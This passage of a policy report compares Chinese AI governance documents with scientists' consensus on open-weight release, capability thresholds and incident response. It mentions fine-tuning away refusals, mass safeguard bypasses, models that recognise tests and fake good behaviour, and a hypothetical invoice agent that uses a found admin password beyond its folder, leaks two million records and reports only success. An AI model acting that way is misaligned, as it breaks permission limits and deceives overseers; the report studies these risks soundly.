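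One risk is that an honest company adapting an open model for its own product may inherit the model's flaws and pass them on to its customers. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. A single weakness in a base model could therefore appear in many products.

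TC260 also warns that open foundation models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Even if the original model has no defect, a criminal can deliberately change it, for example with further training that removes its refusals.

Sheehan and Singer found only one technical countermeasure for these risks, a recommendation to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models. They call it unsatisfying, with good reason. It addresses only inherited flaws, since a criminal will not submit a malicious model for assessment. It also does not specify who should do the assessment, whether it should happen before release, or what should follow a bad result. The timing matters most because the operator of a hosted service can repair it overnight, while a developer who has published weights can only issue a new version and hope that people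 switch to it.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that people may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models, and that nobody can update or repair every copy. It also lists faults of closed models, such as opaque rules that outsiders struggle to audit, so it is not an argument against open release. According to a television interview reposted by 华侨网 in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), 3.0 also prohibits certain acts by people who download and use open models. These prohibitions apply after release and do not restrict the developer's decision to publish.

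### Why China supports open release

A stronger countermeasure would have to limit what developers may publish, which would conflict with Beijing's support for open-weight models. Cheung and Wang attribute much of that support to a shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had only five per cent as much computing power as the United States. When Chinese companies publish weights, developers around the world help improve the models, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. Beijing also offers the models to developing countries, where one Chinese law professor expects them to spread Chinese technical standards.

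Open weights also serve security. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can run a model offline on classified data, without depending on a foreign supplier that could cut them off. Chinese developers also say that cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify open models for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Restricting open release on security grounds is harder when officials believe it also improves security.

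Chinese AI companies are divided over whether to release their models openly. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, technicians at Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, told a visitor that their research team favoured open release while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models. Some of the most capable Chinese models may therefore stay closed for commercial reasons, even if no safety rule requires it.

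### The 2026 debate

By the summer of 2026, Chinese open models were good enough to make the question urgent. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported on 8 July that policy analysts thought regulation might change soon. Eight days later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

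On 17 July Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference to encourage open source. State media took up the theme. A China Daily opinion article, *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026), praised open release for keeping AI from being controlled solely by large corporations. But Xi also called for stronger awareness of risk. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models*, concludes that the government had not yet decided how to balance encouraging open source with managing risk.

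Chinese legal scholars have proposed several ways to regulate the release of open models. At a roundtable held by a division of the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers would only have to file basic, general-purpose technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would face security assessments and export controls, and core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a negative list, under which developers could not publish the weights of a model that people could use to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons.

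Huang's proposal is much closer to the scientists' red line. Chen sorts technology largely by strategic importance, which is a poor guide to danger. A small model trained on certain biological data might have no strategic value and still help a terrorist. Huang's list would also require a test of the model's dangerous abilities before publication, which 2.0 lacks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that proposes graded release, would put more of the burden of proof on developers, who could open a model only with credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks.

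One argument against restrictions is that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little because few people can run them. A senior engineer at Zhipu made this argument to Cheung and Wang, adding that the United States already has stronger models. The argument is more convincing for Kimi K3 than for the lightweight models mentioned in the preface to Framework 2.0. It is also more convincing for large-scale attacks than for weapons advice, because a terrorist with a few questions does not need to run a model at scale.

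Webster suggests that officials may also be counting on China being behind the United States. If the best Chinese open models trail by roughly six months, Americans should encounter new dangers first, and Beijing would have time to block the next release. The lag would not help with models already in circulation, or with a danger that takes longer than six months to appear. Webster thinks that a demonstration of AI-assisted work on a biological or chemical agent could change leaders' minds, but that they might still prefer other safeguards, including filtering training data, to banning open release.

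Safety may also not be the main motive for the restrictions under discussion. A contributor to DigiChina's forum could not tell whether they reflected worry about alignment or about technology leaking. What officials discussed at the commerce ministry's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu suggests the worry is leakage. They considered limits on the most advanced models and, as Cheung and Wang report, raised the idea of treating the leakage or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. By October, new export controls on AI had followed, but AI Safety in China described them as "not the end of open weight".

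### The arms control white paper

China's State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control on 27 November 2025, ten weeks after Framework 2.0. It describes the risks from the convergence of AI and dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". AI Safety in China believes this was the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight those risks explicitly. The white paper also mentions a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

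The white paper also has sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues, but they do not mention dangers from AI. The omission of biology is striking, because the scientists' evidence on weapons concerns biology at least as much as chemistry. But the omission may not reflect a judgement about the risks. AI Safety in China suggests that the authors may have wanted to draw attention to China's role in the workshop, and notes that other government texts refer to biological and nuclear risks from AI. By September 2026, CAC had also warned about AI and biology.

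Other Chinese publications from the same period covered these risks just as unevenly. CAICT's report of 24 November omitted CBRN risks, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance. The World Internet Conference's expert report that month proposed joint international restrictions on the use of AI in sensitive CBRN and missile fields. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, warned that fine-tuned models without their safeguards could make dangerous biological materials easier to obtain and reconstruct.

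In February 2026, Tsinghua's security centre held talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, partly about the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal groups. In March, Lu Chuanying (鲁传颖), Xiao Qian (肖茜) and colleagues (2026) published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a collection of essays with a chapter on terrorists' use of highly capable language models.

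### The four-step test

| Question | Weapons knowledge | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the term present in 2.0? | Yes, with missiles added | Yes, as "open-source" models |
| Is the meaning the same? | Largely, though TC260 stresses access to knowledge and the scientists stress added help | Partly, with more attention to inherited defects |
| Is the safeguard the same? | No, TC260 filters training data and the scientists measure help | Hardly, as TC260 asks for better assessment but sets no condition for release |
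| Is there an enforced duty? | No | No |

China is more likely to require developers to exclude certain training data than to require them to test models before publishing the weights. Chinese standards already cover training data, so their drafters could add a category of forbidden content without changing the policy on open release. A testing requirement would force Beijing to decide which models are too dangerous to publish.

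## Capability evaluation and risk grading

A regulator that wanted to stop the publication of dangerous models would need someone to test what each model can do, a threshold above which a result counts as too dangerous, and a way to check the developer's account. The consensus documents address all three. TC260's Framework 2.0 concentrates instead on how much risk a particular use of AI carries, which it grades on five levels, so the two approaches can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

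### What the scientists ask for

In Oxford, the IDAIS participants called for audits, which require outside evaluators. They later demanded proof of safety in Venice, which would mean testing systems before release. The participants returned to red lines in Shanghai in July 2025, and CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance summarises their statement as a call to set such lines for AI behaviour.

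Developers also need some warning that a model is getting close to a red line, which capability thresholds can provide. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.), which came too late to influence 2.0, explains the procedure. It starts with an estimate of how severe and how likely a harm would be, based largely on tests of the model. The developer or regulator then compares the results with a threshold, often a score on a particular test. A model that crosses the threshold may need stronger safeguards before release, or the developer may have to hold it back.

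The Singapore Consensus gives the example of a model that can substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks, but it does not specify how much help is too much. It is a research agenda, and it lists setting practical thresholds among the open research problems.

Some companies already use thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) has "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse and for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. The company tests how close a model is to each level and applies safeguards accordingly. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) lists other approaches. xAI bases its thresholds on scores in public benchmarks, which outsiders can check but a developer can train for. Another company uses three risk levels to decide whether to release a system. It releases and monitors low-risk systems, restricts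 or withholds those with an identified risk, and does not release high-risk ones.

A test of dangerous capabilities has to show what a model can do even if it normally refuses. Testers therefore sometimes use a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, or give the model extra tools. Even so, the worst behaviour they find is only a lower limit on what the model could do. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use.

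Models can also recognise tests. Apollo Research could not treat its test results for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 as reliable evidence of the model's alignment, because its outputs so often included remarks that it was probably being tested. A dangerous test result is therefore much more informative than a harmless one. This is a reason to set thresholds well below the level at which serious harm begins, so that a model still triggers a response if testers underestimate it.

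Outside evaluators matter because developers benefit from passing their own tests. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies revised their safety frameworks when a model crossed an earlier threshold. New evidence may justify such a change, but a threshold offers little protection if a company can move it whenever a model reaches it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared company frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Many commitments were so vague that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept them.

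Independent testing also raises a secrecy problem. Developers do not want to hand over their models' parameters, and evaluators do not want developers to see the test questions in advance. The Singapore text describes secure facilities where neither side would have to reveal its secrets. Bengio and colleagues consider them technically possible, but little of this infrastructure is in use.

### Three factors and five levels

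According to LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework*, TC260 had already proposed in Framework 1.0 to classify and grade AI systems by their features, functions and application scenarios. SESEC describes this as no more than a concept. In 2.0, TC260 switched to grading risks and added a scale: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. In the announcement that Geopolitechs translates, CAC modestly described the drafters as "exploring" ways to grade risk.

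Three factors determine the risk level. TC260 has since revised them in a draft national standard, which also makes their meaning clearer.

| Factor in Framework 2.0 | What it concerns | Treatment in the July 2026 draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Level of intelligence | How advanced the system is | Kept, as the degree of capability and autonomy |
| Application scenario | Where and for what purpose people use it | Kept, as context and sector, with the type of task as a separate dimension |
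| Scale of application | How widely people use it | No longer a separate dimension |

Only the level of intelligence concerns the system's own abilities. The other two factors depend on how people use it, so the same model can receive different grades in a hospital and in a video game. This makes sense for the many ordinary products where the consequences of an error depend mostly on the setting. ISACA's *Navigating Global AI Governance* explains that the European Union's AI Act also sorts systems largely by intended use, into four categories from minimal risk to prohibited.

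Sheehan and Singer find TC260's grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", which is probably unavoidable in a scheme for every industry. TC260 wants sectoral regulators to adapt the system to their own fields. A banking regulator, for example, knows better than a cybersecurity committee how much damage a faulty credit model can do. But a general-purpose model belongs to no sector before its developer releases it, so no sectoral regulator would have an obvious reason to grade it then, even though the scientists want the most important tests to take place at that stage.

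The grades also have no fixed legal consequences. ISACA writes that security assessments and audits "are required based on the risk level", but a TC260 technical document can only recommend them. The registration rule in Framework 1.0 was closer to a capability threshold, but TC260 did not say what level of capacity would trigger it.

### Two systems, graded twice

Two hypothetical systems illustrate the difference. The first is a highly capable model that 200 researchers at one company use to look for flaws in software. It can find unknown flaws and write working attacks on them with little help. The second is a model with modest capabilities that predicts electricity demand and adjusts supply across a national power grid. It cannot write code or hold a conversation.

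| | Laboratory model | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| Level of intelligence | Very high | Low |
| Application scenario | Internal research | Critical infrastructure |
| Scale of application | 200 users | A whole country |
| Plausible grade by the Chinese factors | Moderate or considerable | Major or extremely serious |
| Threshold for help with cyberattacks | Crossed | Not reached |
| Response under the threshold | Stronger security, and no release without adequate safeguards | None |

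The grid model is the more serious risk under the Chinese factors because it scores high on setting and scale, while the laboratory model scores high only on intelligence. If an assessor weighted the three factors equally, the laboratory model's small number of users and its use in research would lower its grade. The order reverses under a threshold for help with cyberattacks, because neither the setting nor the number of users affects the result.

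The orders differ because the grade describes how a system is used now, while the threshold describes what a model could do, whoever uses it. If the company published the laboratory model's weights, its scale of use could grow from 200 people to hundreds of thousands within days, and criminals could choose the application scenario. An assessor who repeated the grading would then assign a much higher level, but the company could no longer recall the model or contain the dangers that spread with it. The same would be true if someone stole the weights.

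An equally serious problem is that the threshold requires no safeguards for the grid model, even though a wrong forecast could cut off a large city's electricity. Most harm from AI in everyday use will probably come from systems like this one, which have no dangerous abilities but are relied on for critical tasks, and a regulator needs the Chinese factors to identify them.

Regulators could combine the two methods fairly easily. They could keep grading applications by setting and scale, but assign any model above a capability threshold to the highest level, however few people use it. This would cost little, since few models would need the more expensive tests. China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* reports that developers had registered more than 700 generative AI models with CAC by the end of 2025. Presumably very few of them are near the frontier.

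A single intelligence threshold would not be enough for such a rule, because a model can be dangerous in one field and ordinary in others. For example, Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, which Zhipu announced in August 2026, outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark. But it answered only 42.3 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, behind some older models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. An assessor who judged the model by general knowledge alone would underestimate how useful it is to a hacker. The scientists' thresholds avoid this by treating cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy separately.

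### From the framework to a draft standard

Ten days after the release of 2.0, Sheehan and Singer report, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grading system into a national standard. The draft, *Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application Security*, was released for public comment on 15 July 2026. China Briefing, a publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, describes the draft's contents.

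The draft separates classifying risks from grading them. Developers and operators first identify an AI application's types of risk based on its setting, its capabilities and its task, which may be content generation, decision support or autonomous control. They then grade the application by the probability and severity of harm. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition together with derivative risks, and ethics.

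The new dimension for tasks is an improvement because it can distinguish a model that advises the operator of a power grid from one that controls the grid by itself. Both work in the same sector and at the same scale, but only the advisory model leaves a person time to notice an error. Scale is no longer a separate dimension, though it may still affect the grade through severity, because a failure that reaches more people does more damage.

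The draft also bases the overall grade on the highest and strictest standard, so an application with a low risk in one respect and a major risk in another should be graded major. An assessor could no longer let the laboratory model's small number of users offset its ability to attack computer systems. The model might even receive the top grade if the assessor counts the harm that would follow a leak.

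That is not certain, because the assessor also has to estimate probability. CAICT notes that the probability of events such as the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate. There are no past cases to count, and cautious and optimistic estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand. CAICT itself ranks loss of control as a medium-low priority, with low likelihood offsetting extreme severity. Whoever sets a capability threshold has to consider probability beforehand, but the tester only has to determine whether the model has crossed it.

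Another weakness is that the draft covers applications, while many of the scientists' concerns are about models. A company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model often knows little about the data and parameters behind it. As CAICT observes, such a company can only add outside controls, such as filters or a separate store of reliable information. It cannot easily judge whether the underlying model has dangerous abilities. The model's developer could judge this much better but may not have an application to grade.

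The standard was still a draft in July 2026 and is unlikely to have taken effect by the end of that year. China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and calls the 14-month consultation unusually long. The year may be a misprint, since 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the draft was published. Even with the earlier deadline, TC260 would have had less than four months to revise the text and get it approved before the end of 2026.

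Once finished, it will probably be a recommended standard. China Briefing still expects it to become quasi-binding, with state-owned enterprises asking for conformity in their tenders. The consultancy sells compliance advice, so it has some reason to stress the importance of new standards, but Chinese regulators have used recommended standards this way before. Authorities could also attach duties to the higher levels, such as stricter filing or licensing. Until they do, the top grade identifies an application as risky without specifying what the company must do about it.

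In July, TC260 also invited participants to draft separate documents on AI applications in finance, healthcare and broadcasting. The choice of broadcasting before sectors such as electricity suggests that control of information still influences which sectors TC260 addresses first.

### The planned assessment system

The reliability of grades and thresholds depends on the quality of the tests behind them. The governance measures in 2.0 include establishing an AI safety assessment system, which Sheehan and Singer consider particularly notable. LexisNexis found that 1.0 already included a system for testing and assessing AI risk levels. Sheehan and Singer think good evaluations could help China make its most advanced models safer without heavy regulation. They also judge that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind that of the United States.

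CAICT reported in January 2026 that China's AI industry has not agreed on a system of safety benchmarks. Organisations use different methods, data sets and measures, so nobody can properly compare their results, and companies differ widely in how well they can test their own models. CAICT blames the lack of a joint project led by the leading companies with smaller ones taking part.

Chinese tests have also concentrated on different dangers. CAICT says the safety benchmark of the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body it works closely with, tests content safety, data safety and ethics. It contrasts this with METR, an American evaluator that tests whether models have reached the capabilities needed to cause severe harm. A model could score very well on the Chinese benchmark by refusing to produce forbidden images and protecting personal data, and still be very useful to a hacker. The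 frontier category that CAICT added to the benchmark in February 2026 should narrow this gap.

Chinese evaluators know the scientists' methods, but regulators have yet to build them into a system that covers every frontier developer. CAICT discusses models that behave better when they recognise a test. Its recommended remedies include misleading a model about whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and disguising a search for dangerous knowledge as a routine task. The Singapore text describes much the same problem, and both documents cite the same study of models that fake good behaviour during evaluation.

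CAICT would be an obvious candidate to run such a system. It is separate from the companies that develop the models, though three of them, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, supported the preparation of its report. This cooperation gives evaluators the access and practical knowledge they need. It also makes conflict-of-interest rules more important, particularly if a bad result could one day delay a product.

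### What developers do voluntarily

Companies have no duty to test for these dangers, so much depends on what they choose to do. On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments that CAICT had drafted through the AIIA. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists what the firms promised, including dedicated safety teams, rigorous testing, stronger data security and more openness to outside oversight. The promised testing includes red teaming, in which testers attack a model as an adversary would.

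The commitments resemble the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024, which three Chinese firms had signed. The main difference is that companies that signed in Seoul put more emphasis on defining the thresholds at which a risk becomes critical. The Chinese text commits a firm to testing but leaves it free to decide what a bad result means, so a firm could find that its model is dangerous and still release it without breaking any commitment.

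CAICT tried to hold the firms to their promises by asking them to report on their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and pointed to the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples, both of which contain thresholds. In its January 2026 report, CAICT again cites OpenAI as a company that decides in advance how much risk it will accept before release.

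A revised version of the commitments followed at the World AI Conference in July 2025, in a session convened by the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutes that describes itself as the country's counterpart to AI safety institutes abroad. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that five more companies signed, which agrees with CAICT's later total of 22. In the same month, 18 companies disclosed what they had done under the commitments, a high rate of participation for a voluntary scheme. But companies choose what to disclose, and those that find a serious danger have the strongest reason to omit it.

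In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which covers how to identify, evaluate and reduce catastrophic risks. It is the most complete Chinese plan for handling frontier risks, though neither organisation is a regulator. The framework recommends that developers begin their analysis before a model exists. They can predict its capabilities using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. The framework also recommends assessing the model before deployment and monitoring it afterwards.

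A company that predicts early that a model will be good at hacking can prepare its security before training ends, when the model first becomes worth stealing. But scaling laws predict average performance better than particular skills, and CAICT warns that nobody can reliably foresee which new abilities will emerge in a large model. Developers can therefore use predictions to decide when to test, but they still need to run the tests.

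The Shanghai framework appeared two months before 2.0, so TC260 already had a detailed Chinese example of how to manage frontier risks when it published its own broader scheme. A developer can use the Shanghai framework to decide whether to release a frontier model, while the grading system in 2.0 would help a hospital or a bank decide how carefully to use one.

Concordia AI also tests models itself. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. An outside monitor can publish a warning that a company might prefer to keep quiet, but nobody is obliged to act when a model crosses the monitor's threshold.

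### The staged release of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 was a practical test of voluntary restraint. In July, the 2026 Singapore Consensus warned that hacking abilities comparable to those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos would spread, in some cases through open models, and cause disruption within months. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), the model had found vulnerabilities in widely used VMware and Apache projects and in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

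*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. The company also offered to let open-source maintainers have a GLM model scan their code for bugs. This order is sensible because attackers will have fewer flaws to exploit if maintainers can find and repair them before everyone can download the model. However, the delay helps only to the extent that maintainers use it, and many organisations take months to install available repairs.

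Zhipu presented the model as a benefit to defenders, and some evidence supports this. Axios reports that Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests. A threshold that led a developer to block all cybersecurity work would also hinder defenders. It might be better to give verified defenders access first, which is roughly what a staged release can do.

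Zhipu acknowledged that once it released the model's weights, it would be unable to control how people modify the model. Staging the release cannot solve this problem, so the last stage, when the weights come out, most needs a test with a clear limit.

The case still shows that a Chinese developer is willing to delay an open model because of a dangerous capability, even when competitors are releasing theirs quickly. But the decision is largely up to the company. Unless Zhipu sets in advance which results lead to a delay and how long it lasts, outsiders cannot predict what it will do with its next model, or whether commercial pressure will shorten the wait. Other firms also took steps that autumn. In October, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot's Kimi was giving less help with cyberattacks and that ByteDance had a new safety department.

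### The four-step test

Framework 2.0 includes testing and risk assessment under familiar names, but it has no clear equivalent of capability thresholds. The "safety control thresholds" that ISACA mentions in its account of 2.0 belong with the stop switches that let a person interrupt a running system. They do not limit which models a developer may release.

The scientists and TC260 both want stronger measures where the risk is greater, and both take a system's capabilities into account. But the scientists consider a sufficiently dangerous capability enough to require action, while TC260 weighs capability together with the setting and the number of users. The strictest-grade rule in the 2026 draft could bring the two positions closer.

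The safeguards differ in the same way. TC260 proposes an assessment system and asks developers to test for loss of control, but it does not make a model's release depend on the results. The consensus documents do, and they also call for outsiders to check the tests.

The grading system, the company commitments and the Shanghai framework create no enforceable duties. Chinese authorities require public generative AI services to be tested before launch, so they have the means to make an evaluation compulsory. They have not used this requirement to set a capability threshold, and the grading standard as drafted would not set one even if it became binding.

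## Monitoring after release and incident response

No test before release can cover everything people will later do with a model, so the scientists want someone to monitor it in use, with the power to intervene. Chinese authorities were better prepared for this task than for the others, because CNCERT/CC had handled network incidents for more than two decades when it helped draft Framework 2.0. But a procedure for hacked servers may not work when a model misbehaves without any attacker.

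### What the scientists mean by monitoring

In Oxford, the IDAIS participants asked governments to track AI incidents and called for shutdown procedures that reach every copy of a system that has crossed a red line. In Venice, they argued that testing before release is not enough because AI systems will interact unpredictably with users and with each other. Their examples of post-deployment monitoring include continuous automated assessment of a model's behaviour, central databases of incidents, and reports on the use of AI in critical systems. They also suggested automatic checks that safely shut a model down if someone runs it outside the conditions for which its developer has shown it to be safe. The first Singapore Consensus made monitoring and intervention after deployment one of its three main research areas.

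Monitoring after release depends on a company noticing a problem and telling an authority, and on one of them being able to restrict or withdraw the model.

Incident response also requires agreement on what counts as an incident. Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected*, a presentation from Google's Trust & Safety team, distinguishes cybersecurity incidents from AI incidents. A cybersecurity incident, such as malware or unauthorised access, damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. An AI incident concerns the model's output and logic. A chatbot can deceive its user while its server works normally, so security software designed for cybersecurity incidents may miss the deception.

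The international documents did not give TC260 a complete procedure to adopt. In July 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* still described gaps between how incidents are defined, monitored and reported. The paper offers monitoring guidelines and a report template, but only as starting points for aligning existing frameworks.

### What Framework 2.0 asks for

Geopolitechs lists several measures in Framework 2.0 that bear on what happens after release. They come from different parts of the document.

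| Measure | Place in Framework 2.0 | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Version rollback | Safety guidelines, research and development | Model developers |
| Logging | Safety guidelines, operation | Service providers |
| Traceability of AI-generated content | Governance measures | Regulators and standards bodies, then service providers |
| Complaint channels | Governance measures | Regulators, industry bodies and service providers |
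| Shared risk databases | Governance measures | Public bodies, with information from companies |

The last column is partly inference, because Framework 2.0 organizes its guidelines by stage of a system's life cycle and no longer by reader. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, reports that the framework stresses clear security responsibilities for developers, service providers and users. These responsibilities are harder to identify in a list of stages when one company trains a model, another builds an agent on it and a third runs the agent for its staff, because each could claim that another was in charge of operation.

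Logging is the most useful item for the scientists' purposes, since nobody can investigate a failure without a record of it. A log of the questions and answers may be enough for a chatbot, but when an agent fails, an investigator also needs to know which tools it used, which files it opened and whose permissions it relied on.

Traceability applies to AI-generated content, so it is less relevant here than the term suggests. Like content labels, it can help find the source of a fake video, but it does not explain why an agent deleted a file.

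Version rollback belongs with research and development because a company has to build it before an emergency. It works well when an update introduced the fault, but not when the earlier version has it too. It also cannot undo what an agent has already done, such as sending a payment.

Members of the public are often the first to notice a harmful answer, and complaint channels let them report it, but they are unlikely to notice when a model conceals what it is doing.

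Companies could learn of dangers before encountering them if others shared what they knew. Framework 1.0 had already called for a mechanism to report and share threats, along with emergency plans and drills. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260's Framework 2.0 also calls for countries to share information on AI threats as they emerge. A year later, in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance called for industry bodies within China to pass incident notices and other shareable knowledge to security vendors and organisations that use AI. This would spread warnings quickly, but a central database of the kind proposed in Venice also depends on companies reporting their own failures, which they have good commercial reasons to keep quiet.

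### The emergency response guideline

TC260 gave more detailed advice in a practice guideline on emergency response for generative AI services, published on 22 September 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes it as China's first attempt at a structured emergency playbook for generative AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on TC260 guide to generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*, TC260 consulted on a draft for two weeks in December 2024 and adopted the guideline on 15 September 2025, the day Framework 2.0 came out. The draft was written nine months before 2.0 was released, which may be why the guideline does not reflect the new principle on loss of control.

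Concordia AI describes three types of incident. Content incidents involve information that existing national standards define as harmful or illegal. Data incidents include leaks, tampering and poisoning. Cyberattacks include tampering with a model and overloading a service until it stops working. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports ten categories but names the same three as examples, so the two accounts probably differ only in detail. China's 2023 national standard on cybersecurity incidents also has ten categories, and TC260 may well have started from that list.

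The severity of an incident depends on the importance of the affected services and data, the business loss and the harm to society. There are four grades:

- Level 1, especially major, such as large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security
- Level 2, major, such as a mass leak of sensitive personal data
- Level 3, significant
- Level 4, general

The guideline gives very little space to frontier risks. Concordia AI found brief references to cyberattacks carried out with AI, but none to other dangerous misuse, such as help with weapons. The listed content incidents include an AI service sharing techniques for hacking or stealing data. This is close to the scientists' concern about misuse, but the guideline treats it as forbidden information, so a provider could handle it by blocking the answer without examining what else the model can do.

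### An agent that exceeds its permissions

A hypothetical case shows how the procedure would work. A Chinese software company runs an AI agent that processes invoices and may read only one folder. Nobody has attacked the company or told the agent to go beyond that folder, but one night it cannot find a document it needs. It finds an administrator's password in a settings file and uses it to search the whole customer database. In the process it copies the records of two million people to a folder that anyone on the internet can open. It then finds the document and reports that the invoice is ready.

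If the company had followed the guideline, it would already have a response team, escalation rules, regular drills and an up-to-date library of tests. It would also be monitoring the model's inputs, outputs and parameters in real time, as well as the traffic on its systems. In this case, the request and answer were ordinary and the parameters did not change, so only the volume of traffic from two million records would look suspicious. If the agent had opened a single confidential file instead, the company might never have noticed unless it also logged every use of a password or tool.

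Once an alert arrives, the response team has to classify the incident. The agent produced no forbidden content and the incident involved no attacker, so the team would probably call it a data leak. The team would then assign level 2 if the records were sensitive, and perhaps level 3 if they were not.

The guideline calls on companies to notify regulators of significant incidents, and this one would qualify. A binding deadline comes from CAC's separate rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents. Since November 2025, these have required ordinary network operators to report a case of this size to CAC's provincial office within four hours, so the regulator could know about the leak before the next working day.

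A report on the data leak would presumably cover the number of people affected, the kind of data, the systems involved and the company's response. For the scientists, the most important fact is that the model got around a restriction because the restriction blocked its task. That fact might appear in one line about the cause, or only as the misuse of a password. A regulator who later wanted to count such cases would have to read every leak report.

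The guideline suggests containing the damage through measures such as suspending the service and retraining the model. Suspension would stop the agent, since the company runs it on its own servers. Retraining is harder because, if the company built its agent on another developer's model, it may be unable to change the model much. Every other customer of that developer may also be exposed to the same behaviour. In the final stage, a review, the company audits what happened, shares what it has learned and updates its plans and training. Whether the model's developer hears of the case could depend on how widely the company shares those lessons.

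If a firewall had blocked the copying, the agent's behavior would have been the same, but no data would have leaked, and neither the company nor the public would have lost anything. By the guideline's three criteria, this would be a level 4 incident at most, and the company might not record it at all. Yet scientists would learn as much from the blocked attempt as from the leak. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because the same error may cause a crash next time. TC260's grades measure damage, so they are a good basis for deciding how large an emergency response should be, but a poor way to find out which models are becoming dangerous.

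### A new form of oversight or an old one

The guideline is arguably ordinary cybersecurity and content monitoring under a new name. Concordia AI finds that it closely parallels China's existing standards for managing cybersecurity incidents. The industry ministry's trial emergency plan for data security uses the same four grades for incidents in which data is altered, destroyed, leaked, or illegally obtained or used. *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), by the consultancy Trivium China, emphasises content in its headline, although it acknowledges that the guideline addresses a range of risks. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly concludes that China's generative AI standards as a group reflect leaders' worries about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. Consistent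 with this, TC260 gives misinformation as an example of the gravest kind of incident.

However, content monitoring goes beyond traditional cybersecurity because, by Kumakaw's distinction, a harmful answer is an AI incident even if the provider's systems are secure. A provider that checks a model's answers in real time is monitoring the model's behaviour, but only the part expressed in words. That covers most of a chatbot's observable behaviour. With an agent, the dangerous part may be an action that never appears in an answer, as in the invoice case.

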